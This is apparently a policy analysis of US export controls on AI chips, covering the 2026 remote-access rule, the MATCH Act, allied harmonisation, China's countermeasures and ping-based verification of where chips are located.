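In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control chips almost everywhere by issuing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have had nearly free access, while most other countries would each have been limited to importing computing power with a total TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers that make up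 a trained AI model) of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

Chip companies and many foreign governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No replacement followed for a year and a half. During that time the rule stayed in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated earlier guidance.

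As a result, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could get chips more easily. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* traces this to the May 2025 announcement. About a year later, the Commerce Department issued guidance saying it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China wherever their offices were. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and nobody seems to know how many chips the subsidiaries had obtained in the meantime.

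BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, US law would not cover many chips shipped from Taiwan to countries not under an embargo.

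### Renting chips instead of buying them

The controls did not cover cloud rental. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A data centre outside China could therefore rent its chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

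The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with close ties to China. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, in servers worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as security, which makes it hard to say who controlled the chips. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, which it denies. Grunewald estimates that almost half of the computing power available to Chinese companies probably comes from smuggled and rented chips, which controls that follow only lawful sales would miss.

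In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot AI, which had just released Kimi-K3, of obtaining banned chips and of using some remotely through a party in Thailand. BIS's enforcement staff began a review soon afterwards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, the staff listed countries with black markets in chips and, separately, countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because this remote use was legal. Stanciuc adds that Commerce had earlier shelved a draft rule to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, since its powers concern physical goods.

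### The rule of 19 November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a company to get a licence before it exports, re-exports or transfers a listed chip if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to a Chinese-headquartered company. The same applies to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule does not treat computing over a network as an export, and it does not regulate the rental contract.

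"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. It takes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or 334 B200s to exceed that. Nvidia fits 72 of its Blackwell chips into a rack, so a customer would pass the threshold with its fifth rack.

Suppose a Japanese company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Osaka and has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The rented chips have a total TPP of 15.8 million, so a seller who knows of the agreement needs a licence, even though an ordinary sale to Japan, a US ally, would not need one.

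Suppose the Japanese company has only local customers when it buys the chips, and takes on the Chinese developer a year later. The chips don't move, but US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. The data centre's owner or operator would then need the licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

If the operator rents out only 700 chips, the total is 11.1 million and no licence is needed. If it also rents the Chinese developer 100 chips at a second site, the total may be 12.7 million, depending on whether the sites are linked data centres, meaning they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would add them together, and to consider keeping the capacity that serves Chinese customers separate.

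This control also covers foreign equipment that contains any amount of controlled American content. Export law normally disregards a small share of such content.

#### What a seller has to know

Under US export law, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a company ignores what it knows or deliberately avoids finding out more. A server maker therefore could not protect itself by not asking who a data centre's customers are. The rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate their customers, including whether companies in the listed countries own them directly or indirectly.

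The standard still leaves much room for evasion. A front company with plausible paperwork can deceive a seller that asks all the right questions, and the seller has broken no rule. The regulations do not provide an independent way to measure how much computing a data centre supplies to each customer, so BIS relies mainly on ownership records, contracts and its investigators' findings.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products to show each customer, has a similar problem. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company can switch the same chips to training a language model, and the licence rule alone gives BIS no way to detect the change.

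#### Chips already in use

The rule also covers data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. To continue, they must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November.

The legal basis is weaker for chips that have already been exported, because if the customer and its work stay the same, there is no obvious new transfer for BIS to license. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is that the data centre will "face future export restrictions". That could be a serious threat to an operator that needs to buy the next generation of chips, but it might not deter one that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", so BIS may have to defend them in court.

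#### Five more countries

The second main change is that companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them or how many are sent. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for country groups that include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

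Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these reports as monthly. Microsoft could therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one for the same servers. Microsoft would still come under the data-centre control if it rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which gives the governments of the five countries a reason to resent it.

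Commerce also warned countries that they could face import restrictions or tighter licensing if they tolerate evasion of the rule. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless they can show otherwise. Designers from countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. This is meant to stop Chinese designers from having TSMC make AI chips that are described as something else.

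### What 758 chips can do

A threshold of 758 H100s is very low compared with the needs of frontier training. The 10^26 FLOP run worked out earlier takes 2.9 million chip-days:

2,900,000 ÷ 758 = about 3,800 days, or 10.5 years

That assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. If the developer could do all the work at 8 bits with the same efficiency, the run would still take more than five years. Reaching even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take the 758 chips about a year at 16 bits.

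So the rule cannot be meant only to stop single sites from training frontier models. BIS says it wants to deny computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. Short of a frontier run, a cluster of this size can still fine-tune models, run experiments, or serve a large number of users. With 758 H100s, fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take 38 days, assuming it uses 1% of the original compute.

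A low threshold also makes it harder to split up a large training run. Training with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, so a Chinese developer would have to rent space in at least 39 unlinked data centres to stay under the threshold at each one. Members of Tang and Tran's working group had wanted thresholds to fall in proportion to the number of clusters a customer could use, and this threshold is about 1/38 of the size of the cluster needed for such a run. BIS may not have reasoned this way, but the threshold leaves a fair margin against splitting, at least while training across separate sites remains difficult.

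Running a model is much easier to divide than training one, because each data centre can hold its own copies and answer its own users without exchanging results with the others. A Chinese company could spread this work among many independent operators and stay below 12,000,000 TPP at each. Although the rule is meant to cover running models, it may therefore restrict training more.

A low threshold burdens ordinary customers. At their release price, 758 H100s cost about $26 million, which a Chinese bank or carmaker that does no frontier AI work could easily afford. These companies can apply for licences, and BIS could grant them freely, but foreign data centres may decide that Chinese customers are not worth the trouble.

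This already appears to be happening. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis was also tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's digest of its work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These are early reactions, and some of the business could return because the companies may be waiting for licences.

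A large gap remains because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new licence requirement applies when a chip leaves the country, or changes hands or use in a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip installed in Texas. American authorities could at least inspect such a site more easily than one in Thailand. But if the aim is to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese developers, it is strange to let them use data centres in the country with the most chips.

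### How long the rules may last

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still change it after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Its origins give some reason to expect changes. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and took it to mean that the White House had forced Commerce to publish. Commerce must now decide the licence applications, and if it dislikes the rule, it can do a lot to soften it through case-by-case review.

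Congress may soon take away some of the administration's discretion over chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat these exports somewhat like arms sales. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing advanced AI chips for China and other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell-class chips to those countries for two years and make it easier for trusted American companies to ship chips to data centres in friendly countries.

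Congress's power to block sales would be limited, because the president can veto a joint resolution and Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The notice period might matter more, because Congress would learn of each proposed sale before it happened. A ban on Blackwell sales would have a more direct effect, since only BIS policy now keeps those chips out of China, and the administration could change that policy by itself, as it did for the H200.

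The Act is now part of Congress's annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures. By October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Negotiators released a combined text on 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

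Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report of 9 December, confirms that the combined US defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act. The bill also includes the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allies' controls into line with American ones. It was due before the House Rules Committee that day and then needed final votes in both chambers, which Bloomberg expected within days. The negotiators may have changed the earlier committee version of the AI Overwatch Act.

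## What it would take for countries' chip controls to match

When the United States blocks the sale of a chipmaking machine to China but an ally allows the sale of an equivalent one, the American company loses business and China still gets a machine. The MATCH Act, one of the three chip measures in the US defence bill, aims to prevent this by aligning allied controls with American ones. Adopting the same rules may not be enough, because countries can still treat the same sale differently.

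### The parts of harmonisation

Two countries' controls match fully if they share four things:

1. the list: the same items need a licence, with the same performance thresholds
2. the licensing policy: officials in either country would give the same answer to the same application
3. the rules after the sale: both countries treat resale, repair and remote access in the same way
4. enforcement: a company that breaks the rules runs about the same risk of detection and punishment in either country.

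A shared control list is the easiest part to agree on, but it does very little to make controls match if countries license exports differently. Nvidia's H200 stayed on the American control list when BIS relaxed its licensing policy for China in January 2026. An ally that had copied American controls exactly in December, including the licensing policy, would have been stricter than the United States a month later, although neither country had changed its list.

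The defence bill would write part of the licensing policy into law. A former White House official cited in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. According to a South Korean news report, Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), BIS would have to refuse every licence for chips above a set performance level and could not change that level for 18 months. Allies would again have to decide whether to follow.

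Countries differ more in their rules for chips after a sale. American law still applies to a chip after export, whereas European export law applies mainly when goods leave the EU. A European licence can set conditions on later use. Even so, a European country could copy the American chip list, refuse all shipments to China, and still have no law of its own against renting the same chips to a Chinese company.

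Enforcement can fail even when the law is clear. The United States had restricted Huawei's access to TSMC since 2020, but Huawei allegedly got more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### What existing arrangements cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is the main international agreement on exports of conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and most EU countries, but not China.

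Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept technology from the Soviet bloc. A CoCom member needed the others' approval to sell a listed item to the bloc, so members had a common licensing policy as well as a common list. Wassenaar's members agree on a list, but each decides for itself which licences to grant. SIPRI, a Swedish institute for peace research, notes that the members' commitments are political, not legally binding, and that each country carries them out through its own laws.

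Wassenaar's members must also agree unanimously on any change to its control list, so Russia can veto adding new chip technology. Wassenaar would be a poor fit even without Russia, because its founding document says it is not directed against any state, while the American chip controls are directed mainly against China.

The EU goes further by making its common list law. Annex I of its dual-use regulation lists the items that need a licence to leave the EU, but national authorities decide on applications and enforce the rules. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that the EU has no equivalent of BIS. Since Annex I mostly followed the Wassenaar list, Russia's veto affected it too. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes a European Commission proposal to let members adopt controls that Russia had blocked. In 2025 the EU added items of this kind to Annex I, including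 some chipmaking equipment.

The Netherlands had already acted alone in September 2023, when it began to require national licences for some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These are older than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines but can still help make advanced chips. A year later it extended the requirement to more DUV machines, as the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) explains. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection tools.

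The Netherlands controls chipmaking machines outside Annex I, according to *Export control measures on semiconductors advanced production equipments*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database. This contradicts the claim in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control items that Wassenaar does not. For the Netherlands at least, the obstacle to stricter controls is more political and commercial than legal.

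The 2024 change also shows why a company might welcome harmonisation. ASML had needed American licences for two of its DUV models, but the Dutch government took back those decisions and ASML applied to it instead. This had little immediate effect on what ASML could sell. In The Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*, ASML said the change would "harmonise the approach for issuing export licenses" and that it expected no effect on its finances.

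Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Its rule does not name China, but it requires individual licences for exports to most countries outside a group of close partners.

Taiwan cannot join Wassenaar because of its diplomatic status, but it bases its control list on those of the international regimes. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need their own government's permission to supply them. South Korea is a Wassenaar member and controls the items the regimes list, but the December 2024 restriction on selling Korean high-bandwidth memory to China came from the United States.

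Governments of the countries that chips pass through on the way to China are less willing to enforce American policy. Singapore controls strategic goods under its own law, but its ministers have said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends data-sharing agreements and joint investigations with Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is an unlikely partner because it is part of China and the American rules treat it that way.

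### American law where agreement is missing

When allies have not matched its controls, the United States has used the foreign direct product rule to apply its own law to their companies. Its claim to jurisdiction over ASML rests on the American parts and technology in ASML's machines. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the United States could fine a company that disobeys, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

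The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. It told parliament that each country is responsible for its own export controls, and that it had raised its objections with Congress and the administration. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government later called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners.

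The Dutch also have a lot of money at stake. The bill as it stood in October put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue was 27% according to CSIS, but 33% according to a question in the Dutch parliament. ASML expected a share of about 20% in 2026, according to the same question.

Allies have resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months.

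ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because talks with the Netherlands and Japan have gone on for years, the ban would hurt particular companies but not a country's energy supply, and both governments already tolerate American action against smuggling banned tools through third countries. The last reason is weak, because a government can welcome help enforcing a rule it shares and still object when a foreign government overrules its decision to allow a sale.

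The United States also depends on the companies it would threaten. TSMC can't make Nvidia's chips without ASML's machines, so a serious attempt to cut ASML off from American technology would endanger America's own supply of AI chips. ASML depends just as heavily on American parts, so it would be foolish to test the threat.

### Servicing machines already in China

China already has hundreds of older DUV machines. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that gaps in Dutch and Japanese controls allowed Chinese companies to import them. These companies can make finer features than the machines would normally print by exposing the same layer of a chip several times (multi-patterning), and a ban on new sales would not stop them from doing this with the machines they already have.

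Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so, even for equipment their governments would no longer let them sell. The three countries largely agree on which factories and tools matter, but not on what a supplier may do after the sale.

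The *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the US House of Representatives, is meant to close this gap and most others at once. It calls for allies to adopt "countrywide controls", defined as a licence requirement with a policy of denial, covering exports, re-exports, transfers and servicing to anywhere in China. Servicing includes remote help, software updates and staff training. The controlled items would include all immersion DUV machines, whereas current rules restrict only some.

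The bill gives allies little time. Within 60 days of its becoming law, American officials would have to list the equipment and factories it covers. Within 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had matched the controls, or extend American jurisdiction over exports from those that had not. They could delay once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to match them. Allies would therefore have at most 240 days, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate, according to *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis.

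If an ally complied, the United States could lift its own controls on that ally's exports in return, but it would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its rules. So an ally could run its own licensing system only if it made the licensing decisions that Washington wanted.

The version in the December defence bill is softer than the original. Busan Ilbo reports that it still names immersion DUV machines, adds advanced bonding equipment (which joins chips and memory in one package), and keeps the 150-day period. A source told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would also ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy now.

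#### Whether a servicing ban would work

FDD Action says that a ban on servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines could stop working within a year, but doubts it. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment in China are Chinese, and many would probably stay and work for the factories for higher pay. Replacement parts are harder to get. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply substitutes, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry.

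The effect would therefore vary by type of machine. Chinese companies make etching and deposition tools at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, but according to CSIS, domestic production meets only about 1% of China's lithography needs. If the ban does serious damage, it will probably be in lithography. Nobody has tried withdrawing service from a whole country's advanced factories, so estimates of one year or a few years are guesses.

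Matching controls could also disrupt CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML's equipment. CSIS warns that this would worsen the world's memory shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. But CXMT also makes the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs, so the United States cannot easily cut off Huawei's supply while protecting the wider memory supply.

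#### The exemption for Korean factories

Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory in China. The MATCH Act exempts factories that already exist when it becomes law, as long as a company from outside China and the other listed countries still owns and runs them. Busan Ilbo expects both companies' existing plants to qualify under the defence bill. ASML could then keep supplying Samsung's plant in Xi'an while losing CXMT as a customer.

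The exemption makes the law less of a threat to South Korea and to the memory supply. But the same machine, in the same country, would be legal or illegal depending on who owns the factory. Inspectors would have to make sure that machines and spare parts did not move from exempt factories to Chinese-owned ones.

Samsung and SK Hynix need two exemptions for these plants, one from American rules that keep foreign tools out of China and another from Chinese rules that favour domestic tools. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. The two companies have received one-year waivers that let them import foreign DUV machines.

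### Malaysia between two suppliers

Malaysia makes no advanced AI chips, but it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Malaysian government told data centres to comply with the new American licence requirement.

Compliance of this kind is different from harmonisation. Malaysia has no say in the American list or in who gets a licence, and Washington can change both without asking. Malaysia also hasn't agreed to keep Chinese technology out. In September 2026 its government was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chips for a 2 billion ringgit project to hold sensitive state data. According to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, this would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips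 over American ones. BIS warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

Bloomberg's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reported on 9 December that Malaysia was preparing two separate AI systems, one American and one Chinese. In late October, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for a role for American companies. He argued that Malaysia had made room for Huawei in a 5G network after first choosing Ericsson, so it could make room for American companies too. ifeng's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the United States offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's original budget, and that IBM would lead a group including Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

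Malaysian officials reportedly disliked the request, but the outcome suits their wish to stay neutral. *Pax Silica* (2026), a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes that wish as firm. The outcome suits a common system of controls much less, because American licences can set conditions on the American half of the project but give BIS no practical way to check the Chinese half. Malaysia would have little reason to let American officials inspect the Chinese half.

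Customers elsewhere also worry that a foreign government could restrict technology they have already paid for. *The Architecture of AI Leadership* compares AI chips with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying partly because of American control over its software. It suggests that buyers might turn to chipmakers in Europe or Israel. That seems unlikely for now, because neither produces anything close to Nvidia's chips in large numbers. Huawei is the more realistic alternative, but it cannot meet existing demand. Governments such as Malaysia's can threaten to buy Chinese chips to get better terms, but few could equip a large AI industry with them.

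### China's own export controls

China has built a system of export controls that resembles the American one. It covers several materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, above all rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing compounds. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them.

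In October 2025 China went further and announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. Chinese officials would have decided case by case on some uses, including making the most advanced chips. A Dutch machine sold to a factory in Taiwan could have needed Beijing's approval because of its magnets, much as it can need Washington's because of its American parts.

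The announcement gave China something to bargain with. The United States had just published a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to businesses at least half owned by a listed company. In November 2025 both governments suspended their new rules as part of a trade truce. This is good evidence that Chinese pressure can hold back American controls, though the two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, so rare earths may not have been the only reason.

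The same pressure can hurt allies even when they take no part in the bargaining. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly because of the American ownership rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage stopped production at Honda factories in Mexico. CSIS expects a MATCH Act to expose the Netherlands to more retaliation. In April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions laws into a single framework for supply-chain security. Under that framework, a company that stopped servicing Chinese machines to obey the United States might face penalties in China.

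China's embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes its warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. China's own controls can cause the same disruption, and countries in between have reason to distrust both systems.

ChinaTalk suggests that passing the MATCH Act could weaken Chinese pressure. If Congress sets the controls, the president can tell Chinese negotiators that they are not up for negotiation. China might still retaliate, and an administration that wanted a deal could enforce the law loosely. The law would also make it harder for the president to offer relief from controls in return for Chinese restraint, if the two countries ever negotiated over AI itself.

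### Proposals for a new regime

Some proposals are meant to repair Wassenaar. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which would either exclude Russia or carry on without it. This would remove one veto, but about forty countries would still have to agree, and each would still decide its own licences. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* describes the idea as a sign that truly multilateral harmonisation is becoming less viable.

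In *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, written after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Wolf and Weinstein propose a separate regime for a core group of allies. It would add to the existing regimes, three of which include Russia. As evidence that it could work, they point to the joint controls on Russia, for which allies arranged in months, rather than the usual years, to share information and coordinate enforcement.

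The best argument for such a group for AI chips is that it would need few members. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would cover most of the supply chain. Each loses business when it restricts sales, and the restriction achieves little if another supplier steps in, so each has reason to want firm promises from the others. A regime would also let allies influence a rule before it applied to their companies, which the foreign direct product rule does not. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that several chip companies also want a regime so they can plan investments over the long term.

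The main argument against matching controls is that these governments want different things. CEPA's commentary argues that Europe's chief security problem is Russia, not China, and that European countries will not respond well to threats from an American government that has spent a year disparaging NATO. The Netherlands would also lose a far larger share of its most important company's revenue than the United States would. And allies would be committing to a policy that Washington itself does not follow. They would have good reason to ask why ASML should lose sales of older machines when Nvidia is allowed to sell the H200 to China and the US government takes a quarter of the revenue.

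BIS may not be able to negotiate such an agreement now. CSIS says the agency has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back staff contact with foreign governments and lost many of the officials who negotiated earlier agreements.

CEPA's commentary adds that even a complete ban would not change the course of competition with China, because decade-old chips are good enough for modern weapons. That may be true of missiles, but it is a poor argument about AI, which needs large numbers of fast chips.

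A less ambitious agreement looks more achievable than a full regime. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan already control many of the same tools, so they could begin by agreeing on a common list of controlled tools and common rules for servicing them. They could then add a no-undercut rule, which would require a government to consult any member that had refused a sale before approving that sale itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exports of nuclear equipment, has a similar rule. Each government would still make the final decision. Taiwan would have to take part informally, as it does now.

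That would make controls on chipmaking equipment more consistent, but it would do less for finished AI chips, which can change owners or users many times after export. Suppliers could agree among themselves on what to sell to a data centre in Malaysia, but they would still need Malaysia's consent to send inspectors there.

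## Checking where a chip is

Timing a chip's signed reply makes it possible to check the chip's location without sending an inspector. This method is called ping-based location verification, after the "ping" engineers use to time a network connection. It works only if the chip's owner lets the chip reply, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes it as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, not for governments to track the chips secretly.

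### How timing limits distance

The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key inside its own silicon and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip maker's records, which confirms which chip replied.
4. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and calculates how far away the chip can be.

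The signal has to go there and back, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

No signal travels faster than light in empty space, which covers about 300,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds:

300,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2 = 300 km

The chip must then be in Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because a signal travelling at the speed of light, 300,000 km per second, would need at least 30 milliseconds for the round trip. The Chinese island of Hainan is closer to Singapore, at roughly 1,900 km, so a reply has to arrive within about 12 milliseconds to rule out both Hainan and the mainland.

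The random number changes each time, so only a machine that holds the key can produce the right reply. If the number stayed the same, a cheat could record one reply and play it back from a computer next to the server. A company could still disguise its internet address by routing its traffic through Singapore, but the message would have to travel on to the chip and back, which would delay the reply.

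A busy network, an indirect cable route or a deliberate delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer while its key stays secret. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one proves very little. The server can send many challenges and use the fastest reply. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that an owner who deliberately slowed the replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe.

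Showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country is much easier than locating it anywhere in the world. In 2024, IAPS thought chip makers should probably add the first ability as soon as possible, while several problems with the second remained unsolved. Its test case, Japan and China, uses real measurements of internet delays. The distances are convenient because the nearest part of China is about 1,100 km from Tokyo, so a reply to a Tokyo server within 7 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China.

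### A data centre near the Chinese border

Vietnam is harder, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server in Hanoi needs a reply within 2 × 140 ÷ 300,000 = 0.00093 seconds, or just under a millisecond. A good local connection is fast enough. But the measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the maximum distance. The server's operator could subtract the signing time, but only if they know for certain the shortest time the chip needs to sign.

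More landmarks help if they are close enough. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and cables rarely run straight. If the cable is one and a half times as long as the straight line, the server can establish only that a chip 100 km away is within 225 km. The error grows in proportion to the distance.

Suppose a landmark is x km from the chip in Hanoi, on the side away from China. The nearest part of China is at most 140 + x km from the landmark, and the calculated maximum distance is 2.25x. The landmark can rule out China only if:

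2.25x < 140 + x, so x < 112 km

A landmark in any other direction would have to be closer still. On these assumptions, even fifty landmarks in Bangkok, Manila and Singapore could not show whether the chip was in Hanoi or just across the border. For a data centre 20 km from China, the limit is 16 km, so the landmark would practically have to be in the same town. For a chip in Singapore, the landmark could be up to about 1,500 km away.

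According to research cited by AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. If 500 landmarks were spread evenly over the world's land, each would cover a circle with a radius of about 310 km. A chip at the edge of its circle would have to be nearly 400 km from a forbidden border to pass. It would make more sense to put the landmarks near data centres, and border regions would need extra ones.

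Several landmarks in different directions narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of each. They also give some protection if one landmark is faulty or run dishonestly. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service, built to tolerate some false measurements, that located internet addresses to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area it covered. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to show which side of a border a chip is on if it is in a town 20 km away. Locating an internet address is also easier than getting a signed reply from inside a chip.

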